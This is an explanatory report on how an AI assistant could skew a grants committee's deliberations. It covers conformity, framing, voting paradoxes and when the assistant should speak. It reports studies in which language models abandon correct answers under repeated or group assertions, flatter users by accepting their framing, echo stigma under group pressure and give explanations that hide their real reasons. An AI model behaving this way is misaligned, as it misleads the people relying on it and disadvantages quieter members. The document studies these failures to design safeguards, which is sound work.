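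Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that under majority rule, women in groups with few women faced interruptions that were negative on balance, and were then seen as less influential, both by themselves and by others. Under unanimity, the interruptions they faced were positive on balance.

If Ana and Dora are the only women on the grants committee, these results suggest that a majority vote could put them at a disadvantage, though Ana's position as chair may protect her. Requiring unanimity on grants would give every member a veto, but holdouts may be pressured to give in at the end. The draft mandate has a weaker version of this requirement, since the assistant may not report agreement until all five members have confirmed it. It is uncertain whether that would change who speaks, because the experiment varied the rule for making the decision, not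 the rule for reporting it.

### How much the discussion leader matters

Karpowitz and colleagues measured speech and perceived influence but did not focus on whose preferences won. A field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe examined outcomes, using a nationwide series of public meetings on policy. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random, so leaders couldn't pick sympathetic audiences, and systematic differences between one leader's meetings and another's point to the leaders' influence. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2011, first printed in 2006) found that, on many questions, who led the meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded.

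That share is an R², the proportion of the variation that a statistical model accounts for, and it is easy to read too much into. Even leaders with no influence would appear to explain some of the variation by chance. With *k* leaders and *n* meetings, the chance share averages (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). In a hypothetical forum with 10 leaders and 31 meetings, that would be 9/30, or 30%. Humphreys and colleagues published a note on interpreting the R² and a confidence interval for it alongside their data.

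Even a much smaller effect would matter to a standing committee such as the grants committee, where Ana can influence decisions in the same direction every month. A national forum has many leaders, who influence it in different directions.

### Repeated claims and missing speakers

An assistant has only what members say or send to it. In the roof example, it would see 3.6 mentions of reasons to delay and 1.8 of reasons to repair, but not the facts Dora hasn't shared. Half of the text in its context (everything it can read at once) is Ana's, so her phrases are the easiest to reuse.

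Researchers often describe models as conforming when they abandon a correct answer after other speakers endorse a wrong one. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the speakers are necessary. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions, inserted some text, and asked again. In the main test, the text was six lines supporting whichever wrong answer the model had rated most likely. The results below cover questions the models answered correctly the first time.

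| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer suggested | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statement from six numbered persons | 57.4% |
| Conversational statements from named people, such as "I'm fairly sure" | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

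Of the 69.1-percentage-point rise between the request to double-check and the expert panel, 56.2 points appear with no speaker at all, and the expert panel adds the other 12.9. A test that compared only those two conditions could wrongly credit the experts with the whole rise. Asserting an option that didn't exist changed only 15.2% of answers, so the models needed a plausible answer to move towards. Rewording the six lines made almost no difference.

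Ana doesn't necessarily sway a model more by saying the same thing six times. When Hu and Qu varied the number of lines for two of the models, a single bare assertion overturned 91.6% of correct answers and six copies overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six different speakers. The more serious problem is that people repeating one source can sway a model as much as people who agree independently. If Ben and Chidi both repeat a cost estimate from Ana's finance paper, the committee still has one estimate, but a model may treat it as three people's evidence.

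These results suggest that removing names from a transcript, often proposed as a way to make an AI impartial, may do little, because the claims stay in the text. It could also do harm, since bare statements moved the models more than statements from numbered persons did, although the difference varied by model. Without the name, "Ben thinks the roof will last five years" becomes "The roof will last five years," which loses the doubt and reads as a fact, and this month's summary may be part of the model's context next month. It is probably better to list each claim once, with the people who made it and the evidence behind it.

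### The order of messages

As chair, Ana usually speaks first. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models play all the participants in simulated chatrooms and compared the results with human chats. Keywords from the first seven turns kept more of their weight through the rest of the models' conversations than through the rest of the human ones. This is a primacy effect, in which early material has more influence than later material. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning showed less of it, so it may matter less with some recent systems. In a committee, the effect could lead an assistant to keep filing remarks under "the deficit" long after Dora has moved the discussion to the Friday club.

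Speaking order also affects which answer wins when models debate. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, set up debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds on 798 multiple-choice questions, and the majority answer at the end counted as the group's. When the two sides started with different answers and the debate settled on one of them, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was also lower when the stronger model spoke last, at 66.4% compared with 68.8%.

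This looks like deference to the first speaker, but a stronger model that spoke last also faced an early majority, because it had already received two messages from copies of the same weaker model, which would often agree. Hu and Qu's result adds another possibility, that the model was influenced mainly by the answer already in the text and hardly by who had given it. The debates had no version with the speakers removed, so they can't show which explanation is right.

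The order effect can also reverse. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models received a set of independently written opinions and were influenced more by the later ones. This may be because the first message in a live debate shapes all the later ones, while opinions written in advance can't respond to each other. A committee that sends the assistant five written submissions at once can have it summarize them in several different orders and compare the summaries. If the assistant follows the meeting as it happens, members can write down their positions before Ana opens the item.

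### Titles and confident wording

Transcripts often label speakers, as in "Ana (chair)", and these labels may affect an AI's judgment. In the workplace tests in the previous section, one model of four became less accurate when job titles conflicted with the stated ranking. Hu and Qu found that the word "expert" alone did little and that most of the extra effect came from presenting the speakers as a panel. When the models had no answer options to choose from, the panel's advantage over bare text shrank to 2.1 points. A title probably matters less than how much its holder talks, but a committee can check by swapping names and titles in the transcript.

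Bian and colleagues report a "social role bias", meaning that models over-represent professionals when asked to invent participants. Professionals made up between 26.6% and 62.2% of the invented characters, depending on the model, compared with 10.4% of the world's workforce. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations such as cleaning made up at most 6.4%, compared with 40.2% of the workforce. Books show a similar skew, which suggests that the models learned it from text. For the grants committee, the risk is to people outside the room. If asked who would be affected by closing the youth centre, an assistant might list teachers and social workers before the cleaner who would lose her job.

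Xu and colleagues prompted some of their debating models to be more or less agreeable. Making the stronger model less agreeable raised its share of victories by 9.6 points when it spoke last, and making it more agreeable cut that share by 11.1 points. Prompts for extraversion made the models' arguments longer but gave neither side a consistent advantage.

So Ana's certainty may influence the assistant separately from her word count. But hedged remarks in Hu and Qu's test moved models about as much as flat assertions, so firm phrasing alone may not explain her influence. Models also express confidence that has little to do with the evidence. When they switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 92%, and their explanations rarely mentioned the inserted text. If a committee asks an assistant why its summary opens with the deficit, the reason it gives may not be the real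 one.

### Agreement under group pressure

Bian and colleagues examined two datasets of answer comparisons that developers use in training, and found that the datasets favoured responses that were positive in tone and repetitive in meaning. An assistant trained on such data might describe a tense meeting as constructive and record Dora's objection as a useful addition to Ana's plan.

*SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that group conversations make matters worse. The paper studies stigma, meaning negative labelling that lowers people's status or excludes them. Its benchmark has 1,138 single messages to an assistant and 1,388 conversations among four speakers that end with a request for advice or wording. A similar case would arise if several members of a grants committee agreed that teenagers would only wreck a repaired building, and then asked the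 assistant to word the refusal.

Across eight models, 31.0% of replies to single messages expressed stigma, compared with 69.2% of replies to group conversations. Active pushback fell from 14.6% to 4.8%. The models seem to have been able to detect the stigma, because when Fong and colleagues asked them directly whether it was present, they were right slightly more often about group conversations than about single messages. Among the single messages, replies expressed stigma in 69.0% of cases when the user was stigmatising somebody and in 12.8% when the user was the target, which fits the models' habit of accepting a user's framing.

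In the ordinary conversations, which included the target of the stigma and a defender, 79.9% of the assistant's replies expressed stigma. In others, the researchers increased the pressure on the assistant by replacing both with people who backed the stigmatising speaker, and the share rose to 97.5%. Having an objector present evidently helped, although most replies expressed stigma even then.

Hu and Qu's finding changes how to read this result. Replacing the defender removed an objection from the text and added more statements on the other side, so the models had different content as well as a more united group. Fong and colleagues didn't test the same statements without speakers, and their group conversations differed from the single messages in length and structure. The models may have yielded to a majority, or they may have carried out a request using the only premises available. Hiding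 how many people hold a view could help in the first case, but in the second, somebody has to add the missing objection to the text.

### From simulations to a real committee

None of these four model studies placed an AI in a meeting with people. Bian et al. and Xu et al. studied conversations between models. Fong et al. had one model reply to conversations that other models had written, and Hu and Qu's models answered quiz questions without any conversation.

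The findings about how a model handles text should carry over best to a committee's assistant, which also works from text. Fong and colleagues' set-up is the closest, since several people speak and then ask for help with wording. The debate results carry over less well. Xu and colleagues' models each had a vote and could change their answers every round, while the grants committee's assistant has no vote and the committee's members have long memories and reputations to protect. Ben is less likely than a model to abandon his view of the roof just because Ana spoke before him.

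Most of the questions in the quiz and debate studies also had correct answers, which Ana and Dora's dispute does not. A model might be swayed more by one member's wording when there is no correct answer to weigh against it, but these experiments can't confirm that. The results are still worth considering even though most of the models are small or no longer the newest, because in the one model family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, the larger models were more easily swayed.

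The human studies are also limited, because many of them used groups of students or strangers who met once, whereas committee members have a history together. No study here tracks the feedback loop that would worry a real committee most, in which the assistant opens its summary with Ana's question, members respond to the summary, and the next summary contains even more about Ana's question.

A committee can look for signs of each cause in its own records. Every sign also has an innocent explanation, so one instance proves little, but a sign that favours the same person month after month deserves attention.

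| Cause | Visible sign in the transcript or summary | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts crowd out private ones | Members keep returning to the finance paper, and nobody responds when Dora adds a new fact | The fact made no difference to the choice |
| Speaking time passes for leadership | The summary attributes to "the committee" a view that only Ana argued for | The others confirmed that they agreed |
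| Low status and interruptions | One member's turns often break off, and nobody returns to the point | The chair was enforcing the same time limit on everyone |
| The discussion leader steers the outcome | The final list of options matches the list Ana gave when she opened the item | Nobody had another option to suggest |
| The model treats an echo as evidence | The summary says "several members found" when all of them relied on one source | The members had checked the source separately |
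| Early messages set the terms | The headings keep the first speaker's words after the discussion has moved on | The committee had agreed on that wording |
| A title adds weight | The chair's position comes with reasons, and other members' positions come without them | The others gave no reasons |
| Confident wording adds weight | "I'm certain it can wait" in the transcript becomes "it can wait" in the summary | A surveyor's report supports the claim |
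| Training rewards agreement | "I oppose this" becomes "Dora raised a concern", or the summary announces a consensus that nobody confirmed | Dora softened her position later in the meeting |

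## Putting the question without adopting one member's framing

A chair's list of options comes from the question the chair has in mind, so a committee that wants to consider other options has to look at the question first. Two small voting examples show that framing can decide the result even when no member's views change.

### One application, two verdicts

Suppose a scout troop applies to the grants committee for money to repair the floor of its hut. The committee's rule is to fund a repair only if the need is real and the repair is affordable. The members judge the application as follows.

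| Member | Is the need real? | Is the repair affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chidi | Yes | No | No |
| Dora | No | Yes | No |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 3–2 |

If the assistant asks "Shall we fund the repair?", the application fails by three votes to two. If it asks about need and then about affordability, a majority answers yes to each, and the committee's rule requires it to fund the repair. The results differ even though every member has followed the rule correctly and nobody has changed their mind.

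List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Lawyers already knew a version of it from courts where several judges decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits Kornhauser and Sager with describing the legal version in 1986 and traces earlier forms to 1922 and 1952.

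The mismatch can be even worse. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

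List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold doesn't remove the problem. They considered rules that accept any combination of rational individual views and treat all members alike and all propositions alike. No such rule can guarantee that a group's judgments will be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The proof needs only two members and two propositions, together with their conjunction and its negation. The theorem is related to Arrow's better-known theorem about rankings.

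A committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the premises, which would give the scouts a decision with reasons. But choosing the premises is already part of the framing. List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell which propositions are premises and which are conclusions. Chidi may reason from the state of the budget to a refusal, while another member starts out firmly believing that the troop shouldn't get the money and concludes that the committee can't afford it.

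Voting only on the result respects what most members want, but it makes the refusal letter hard to write. Most members think the need is real, and most think the town can afford the repair, so the committee can't give lack of need or lack of money as its reason for refusing.

The committee could also require larger majorities. List showed that when a group votes on *k* propositions, the accepted ones never contradict each other if each must have the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. Here *k* is 3, so the committee would accept a proposition only if more than two-thirds of its members, at least four of the five, voted for it. It would agree only that the hut needs a new floor and would have no decision on paying for it.

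Discussion may do better, since only Dora has to change her mind. If the others convince her that the need is real, she will support the grant, and it passes by three votes to two. If they convince her that the repair is unaffordable, the affordability premise fails and the refusal makes sense. An assistant therefore pushes the group towards one result or the other just by asking Dora to say more about the need or about the budget. Dora can also get the refusal she wants from a vote on the premises by calling the repair unaffordable, which she doesn't believe.

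The committee should decide whether to vote on the reasons or the result before anyone knows how the votes will turn out. The assistant can then collect answers to all three questions and tell the members if the answers conflict. It can do the same across meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may support each decision, but the earlier ones limit what the party can sensibly decide next. Few members remember the January minutes, but an assistant with access to them could point out any conflict.

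### When the last option wins

At another meeting, the committee has money left over for one purpose. It can repair the library lift, start a new reading programme or save the money. The members rank the options like this:

- Dora and Emil put repair first, then the new programme, then saving.
- Ben and Chidi put the new programme first, then saving, then repair.
- Ana puts saving first, then repair, then the new programme.

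Repair beats the programme by three votes to two, the programme beats saving by four to one, and saving beats repair by three to two. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

| First vote | Winner | Option that enters last | Final result |
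|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or programme | Repair, 3–2 | Saving | Saving, 3–2 |
| Programme or saving | Programme, 4–1 | Repair | Repair, 3–2 |
| Saving or repair | Saving, 3–2 | Programme | Programme, 4–1 |

Whichever option enters last wins. The top row is the most troubling because the committee saves the money even though four of its five members would rather have the reading programme.

This can happen without anyone planning it. "Which project do we like best, and is it worth the money?" is an ordinary way to put the question, and it makes saving the last option to enter. Ana can choose that order under the chair's formal authority over the timetable, but an assistant might choose it just because the sentence reads well. "Do we want to start something new, or should we save? And is that more urgent than the lift?" sounds equally reasonable but leads to the repair.

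Members who see the cycle coming can vote tactically. In the top row, Dora and Emil could back the programme in the first vote. It would then win the final vote too, and they would avoid the option they like least. They can do this only if they know how the others rank the options. It is safer for the assistant to ask for complete rankings, check all three pairs and report any cycle to the committee before a vote.

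### Agreeing what the dispute is about

Cycles are less likely when members agree on what the options have in common. Suppose everyone accepts that the question is how much money to commit now. Saving commits none, the programme some and the lift repair all of it. Ana most wants to save, so she should then like the repair least and would move the programme above it. The programme would beat the repair by three votes to two and beat saving by four to one, so it would win whatever order the votes were taken in. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite point on a line, here the amount committed, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

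But the choice of line can decide the winner, so an assistant that proposes the "main dimension" of a dispute may be influencing the outcome. If the committee decides instead that the question is how far to expand what the town does, with repair halfway between saving and a new programme, Ben and Chidi would have to rank repair above saving, and repair would win. If the line had saving in the middle, saving would win. Each shared framing removes the cycle, but each produces a different winner.

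Donald Schön and Martin Rein argued in *Frame Reflection* (1994) that some policy disputes are hard to settle with evidence because the sides frame the problem differently, and each framing affects which facts seem relevant. They wanted the parties to examine their own framings as well as each other's. If Ana and Dora follow this advice, they may still disagree about the youth centre, but they will know why the surveyor's report didn't settle the argument.

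Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe in more detail what people can agree on while still disagreeing about the decision. They call this agreement meta-consensus and divide it into three kinds. Members can accept that each other's values are legitimate, that each other's disputed beliefs are credible, or that they face a particular set of choices. Ana could accept that keeping the Friday club open is a legitimate aim without ranking it above a balanced budget.

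In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) applied the idea to a four-day citizens' jury held in 2000 on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in northern Australia. Its twelve members ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. They never reached full agreement, but by the end they agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it in some form. The case also shows why an assistant shouldn't infer a person's framing from their vote. Two groups in the analysis wanted to upgrade the road. One put the community's needs first and saw no environmental damage. The other put the environment first, believed the road was doing damage and thought better construction would reduce it.

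Discussion can also weaken the effect of one-sided wording. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave people decision problems that described the same outcomes either as gains or as losses, a change that often alters people's choices. The effect shrank greatly when people also saw the opposing wording or talked with others who had read it. It shrank less when they talked only with people who had read the same wording.

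This is encouraging for a committee that puts Ana's and Dora's questions side by side. But Druckman's wordings were logically equivalent, so people who noticed this had a reason to choose the same way under both. Ana's and Dora's questions bring in different options. Seeing both won't remove that difference, but it makes it harder for either of them to win just because nobody else wrote a question down.

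### How readily models accept a framing

An assistant that answers a question as the chair framed it may also be showing a measurable form of sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "accepting framing" and counts it when a reply adopts a user's assumptions without challenging them. In one example, someone who has had bad falls and near misses with cars while longboarding asks how to become more fearless. A reply that gives tips on courage accepts the framing, while one that suggests fear may be protecting the person challenges it.

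Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had human answers, gave them to eight models, and had one of the eight, GPT-4o, score all the replies. On average, the models accepted the asker's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for the humans. The humans also accepted most framings, which is often sensible, so a good assistant shouldn't try to challenge every one.

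Those models are now old. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters collected newer models' replies to posts whose writers a forum had judged to be at fault. Overall, the habit was still widespread.

| Model | Framing accepted in the consumer app | Framing accepted through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 92.7% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.9% | 44.9% |
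| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.9% | 63.4% |

These rates may be too high. When two people rated 100 of the replies without knowing which model had written them, one found accepted framings in 31% and the other in 36%, while the automated judge found them in 53%. The figures also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as the app's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. One trial doesn't reveal much about a model either. When the researchers submitted the same post to an app three times, the judge gave all three replies the same framing label only 73.5% of the time, so a committee should repeat its own tests.

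Telling a model to challenge the user doesn't solve the problem either. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, its framing score improved significantly, but its challenges were superficial compared with those of the human advisers. For the grants committee, a superficial challenge might be one sentence on whether the deficit is the only consideration, followed by the same list of savings. The response would appear to offer a second framing, but the members would see none of the options that framing would suggest.

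How a member words an opinion also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, adding a correct or incorrect opinion worded in one of 21 ways. Models of every size were susceptible. Opinions had the most influence when presented as shared by the user and the model, as in "we think", and the least when attributed to another AI. Chairs often say "we". "We think the deficit has to come first" may therefore influence an assistant more than the same claim under Ana's name, even if only Ana thinks so. The study tested one user at a time on facts with known answers, so its results may not fully transfer to a committee's dispute over what to ask.

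*SWAY* (2026), which introduces another measure of sycophancy, cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. As a simple precaution, the assistant can turn "I think we must close the deficit" into "How could the committee close the deficit?" before working on it. The rewording removes some of the pressure to agree but keeps Ana's assumption about what matters, so the assistant still has to present Dora's question beside it.

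### Writing the questions down first

Two older methods for running groups give members a chance to set out their own questions before the chair's question shapes the discussion. In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, members sit together but begin by writing ideas in silence. They then read the ideas out in turn while somebody records them, discuss them to clear up misunderstandings, and vote on or rank them privately. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, members work separately. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually for several rounds.

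Both methods separate thinking of an idea from hearing what the most confident person thinks. Delphi also conceals who said what, which protects junior members but makes it harder to ask somebody what they meant. Five colleagues who know each other's concerns would probably recognise the authors anyway. The grants committee could therefore borrow the silent writing from the nominal group technique and the written summary from Delphi:

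1. Before anyone speaks, each member privately writes the question they think the committee should answer, along with a first view and the main reason for it. Ana does the same, and nobody sees another answer until all five are in.
2. The assistant lists the distinct framings in random order and at similar length. For each, it states what the committee would be deciding, which options count and which considerations matter.
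3. Each member corrects the account of their own framing.
4. The committee chooses one question or keeps several.

Suppose the item is the youth centre roof. Ana asks how to close the deficit, and Dora asks which service young people would lose. Ben writes, "Can the roof wait until next year?" Chidi writes, "What will it cost us if the roof fails this winter?" Emil writes, "Could the Friday club meet somewhere else?"

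An assistant in a hurry will merge Ben's question with Chidi's because both concern when to do the repair. Chidi might object that Ben's version makes waiting the default unless someone proves it dangerous, while his own requires the group to establish the cost of waiting. A workable rule is to merge two framings only if they allow the same options and considerations and both members agree. Emil's question allows an option that nobody else had written down, although he spoke only 15 words at the earlier meeting.

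The correction step matters because the assistant may turn an unfamiliar framing into a more common one, for example by reducing Dora's question to a side effect of Ana's savings. Under the draft mandate, Dora can restore her question in one line, and Ana can't reword it.

Members who write down their first views may feel obliged to defend them, so those views can stay private until the discussion ends. Members can then see whether they changed their minds, and the assistant has less excuse for claiming that everyone agreed from the start.

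The last step is the hardest, because votes on questions can run in a circle just as votes on options can. But the committee doesn't have to narrow the list to one question. It could keep any question that two members want answered, pool the options from all of them, and have the assistant describe each option under each question. For example, moving the Friday club to a school hall would do well on Dora's question and might do well on Ana's if the school charges little rent. It would leave Chidi's unanswered, because the roof could still fail. Members would then debate the same options while weighing several considerations.

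The procedure takes a committee perhaps fifteen minutes and some extra reading, which is too much for a routine decision such as approving last month's expenses. It makes sense for expensive or irreversible decisions, or when any member asks for it. A majority shouldn't be able to refuse such a request, because a majority that likes the existing question has little reason to look for another.

### Neutral, multipartial or corrective

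Once the assistant has the members' framings, it still has to decide how to put the question to the committee. It could look for one neutral wording. It could be multipartial, stating each framing and the case for it as strongly as possible. Or it could give extra help to members whose views usually get less attention, to correct for that disadvantage.

| Approach | What the committee might read | Main risk |
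|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "What should the committee do about the youth centre roof?" | A plain wording conceals the framing it has adopted |
| Multipartiality | "How can the committee balance its budget this year?" and "How can it keep the Friday club running?", each with its strongest reasons | A weak case looks as strong as a good one |
| Deliberate correction | Dora's and Emil's questions first, with extra help to develop them | The assistant decides who deserves help |

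Critics of neutrality say no wording is neutral. The sample question supports them, since it treats the matter as one about a roof, which leaves little room for Emil's idea of moving the club. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a group of political theorists who suspect that neutral-looking theory tends to serve the powerful. One of them, Iris Marion Young, argued that people who appeal to the common good can equate it with the interests of stronger groups and ask weaker groups to drop their particular concerns. On the grants committee, "sound finances" sounds like everybody's concern and "the Friday club" like a special interest. An assistant looking for the most general wording could arrive at Ana's question without intending to favour her.

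The objection is true, but the committee should still take care over wording. Members can tell that "Should we waste more money on the youth centre?" is worse than "What should we do about the roof?" A practical test is whether each member could give their first view as a direct answer, without disputing the question. Emil can't answer a question about the roof with "move the club". He could if the question were "What should the committee do for the youth centre and the people who use it, given this year's deficit?" That wording still puts the centre ahead of every other call on the budget, so Ana may want to change it. Once all five can answer the question directly, it is usable, whether or not it is strictly neutral.

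Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that even theorists who distrust consensus want some test of which claims deserve respect. Chantal Mouffe, for example, rejects differences that involve subordinating other people. The committee still has to judge the framings, even after hearing the best statement of each.

Multipartiality seems the best default for the discussion, because it makes the disagreement visible and doesn't require the assistant to find neutral wording. But it can misrepresent a member when the assistant writes a far better case than the member could. If Ben's only reason for waiting is that repairs are a nuisance, a polished paragraph on phased capital spending misrepresents him. The assistant should offer any argument of its own separately and let Ben decide whether to adopt it.

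Deliberate correction is harder to justify when it affects the content. Dora may be at a disadvantage because Ana chairs the meeting, but that doesn't make Dora's view of the roof more likely to be right. Emil may have said little because he had little to say. Help with the process, such as more time to write or an offer to translate, is easier to defend because it improves a member's chance of making a case without making the case seem stronger than it is. The committee should authorise such help in its mandate and make it available on the same terms to anyone who needs it, including Ana, who might need it when the other four have already made up their minds.

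Whichever approach the committee chooses, it has to judge the assistant by what the assistant writes. *SWAY* cites research in which sycophantic replies changed people's moral decisions even though the models' output described their reasoning as neutral. A label such as "neutral summary" is therefore poor evidence that the summary is neutral.

### When a framing rests on a mistake

A committee that gives every framing a fair hearing could waste an evening on a question with a false premise. If the finance office misread a column and there is no deficit, "How can we close the deficit?" is not worth discussing. But a question based on a mistaken fact may still be worth asking once the fact is corrected. If the deficit is £20,000 and Ana thought it was £50,000, the assistant should correct the figure and keep her question.

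One way to tell these cases apart is to correct the fact and ask whether there is still something to decide. Dora's question assumes that delaying the repair would cost young people a service. If the surveyor finds that the leak affects only a storeroom and the Friday club can carry on as usual, her question no longer needs an answer this year. She may still want to ask what happens to young people if the leak spreads. So the assistant should show her the finding and its source, and invite her to revise or withdraw the question. If she refuses, the committee can set the question aside and record why, but the assistant shouldn't delete it.

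The AI should be more patient when the evidence is disputed. If one surveyor says the roof will last five years and another says one winter, neither Ben's question nor Chidi's rests on an established error, so the AI can keep both and mark the assumption next to each. Niemeyer and Dryzek go further. In their account of acceptable disagreement over beliefs, people's own reports that pollution has damaged their health could count as equally valid as epidemiological evidence that contradicts them.

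That goes too far for a body that spends public money. Residents may notice an illness that is missing from the statistics, and their reports are a good reason to look again. But they are weaker evidence of its cause than a well-run study, and an assistant that presented the two as equal would mislead the committee. It can keep the residents' question, "Is this making us ill?", and still say plainly which answer the evidence supports.

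The assistant needs to apply the same standard to everyone. Cheng and colleagues warn that challenging a user's framing can itself be inappropriate, and a model could easily fact-check quiet members' questions but not the chair's. Listing the factual assumptions behind all five questions before checking any of them would make such unequal treatment easy to spot.

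## Taking part in the live discussion

After every remark, an assistant that follows the meeting has to choose whether to speak, whom to address and what to say. Suppose Ben says the roof can wait until next year, and the assistant has read a report in which the surveyor expects it to last only one more winter. The assistant could correct him at once, wait to see whether Chidi does, or stay silent. If it speaks, it can address Ben, Chidi or everyone, in the shared chat or in a private message. It can ask a question ("Has anyone read the surveyor's report?"), summarise ("Ben would wait and Chidi wouldn't") or propose something ("You could patch the roof now").

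Each choice has a drawback. Correcting Ben publicly may embarrass him, but correcting him privately leaves the other four without the fact. A private message to Chidi gives one side an argument that the other side can't anticipate. Questions leave most of the thinking to the members but still direct their attention, and a proposal introduces an option that nobody on the committee suggested.

### Deciding when to speak

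The simplest rule is for the assistant to speak only when somebody asks. Members keep control, but whoever asks most decides what it works on. That would probably be Ana, while Emil would have to break into the conversation to get any help. Under this rule, the assistant also can't warn the committee about a problem nobody has noticed.

Another option is to use fixed triggers. *Diplomat* (Hogan et al., 2021) describes a chat agent of this kind, tested before the current language models existed. The agent suggested links and topics after two minutes of silence. It also addressed anyone who had been quiet for eight messages and anyone who had sent more than half of a run of eight or more messages. Members can know such rules in advance and check that the agent applies them to everyone. But a message count doesn't show whether Emil is shy, bored or busy reading the surveyor's report.

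The third option is to let the model decide when to speak, and models are poor at this. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed discussions in groups of two to four. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group, and marked the ideal, earliest acceptable and latest acceptable places for each one. The researchers then gave the messages to 15 models and replayed the discussions one turn at a time, asking them after every turn whether to post.

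| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's ideal turn | Fell within a participant's acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, able to see the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| People who weren't in the discussion, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, choosing from the full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| A random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

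Nearly all of the models' mistakes in live discussion came from posting too early. They posted before anyone's window had opened in 46.4% of cases and after every window had closed in 1.0%. In 92.8% of their explanations for speaking, the models gave only the message's relevance to the current turn as a reason, and in 0.14% they mentioned the option of waiting.

Part of the problem is that a model deciding after every turn whether to speak needs only one wrong "yes" to speak too early. Suppose the best moment to speak is turn 25, about halfway through a typical discussion in the study, and the model has an independent 5% chance of a wrong "yes" at each earlier turn. The chance that it speaks before turn 25 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A model therefore needs a very high threshold for speaking at each turn to get the timing right over a whole meeting.

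The participants agreed on an exact ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% had a window that everyone accepted. So a committee's assistant doesn't need to find the perfect moment, and can usually wait a few turns. However, the participants were judging with hindsight, and nobody in the replayed discussions could react to the new message.

The decision is easier when the assistant has a narrower job. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that reads a shared document and speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact, after giving people a chance to fix the error themselves. The agent also shows its source on screen. Under this rule, the assistant would give Chidi time to answer Ben before it quoted the surveyor. The rule doesn't help with Ana and Dora's dispute over what matters, because no document contains the right answer.

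### What current assistants do

Commercial products have used all three approaches. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a shared conversation in which ChatGPT decided when to respond and members could call on it by name. Each group could write its own instructions, so a committee could include its mandate. But the choice of model depended partly on the subscription of the person ChatGPT was answering, so Ana and Emil might have received answers of different quality. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. The company says it wants to keep the product simpler while it looks for other ways to make ChatGPT collaborative.

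Microsoft's Facilitator, an AI agent for Teams meetings, relies mostly on fixed triggers. Microsoft says it takes notes, posts the agenda, asks for goals if there is no agenda, runs a timer and alerts people when the meeting overruns. If members mention an absent colleague several times, it tags that person in the chat. It also recaps decisions and open questions halfway through and before the end. It answers members' questions only when they address it by name.

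Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) describes a feature, due from February 2027, that will let Facilitator make more decisions of its own. If someone asks a factual question and nobody responds, the agent will search the web and post an answer in the chat. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting on average, a cautious rate given that models tend to speak too early.

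These products give some members more control than others. During a Teams meeting, only organisers and presenters can switch Facilitator on or off, so on the grants committee Ana would probably decide. Any participant can edit the AI's notes, which means Ana could reword Dora's position even though the draft mandate forbids it. A committee that uses Facilitator would have to enforce that clause itself, for example by comparing the notes with the transcript.

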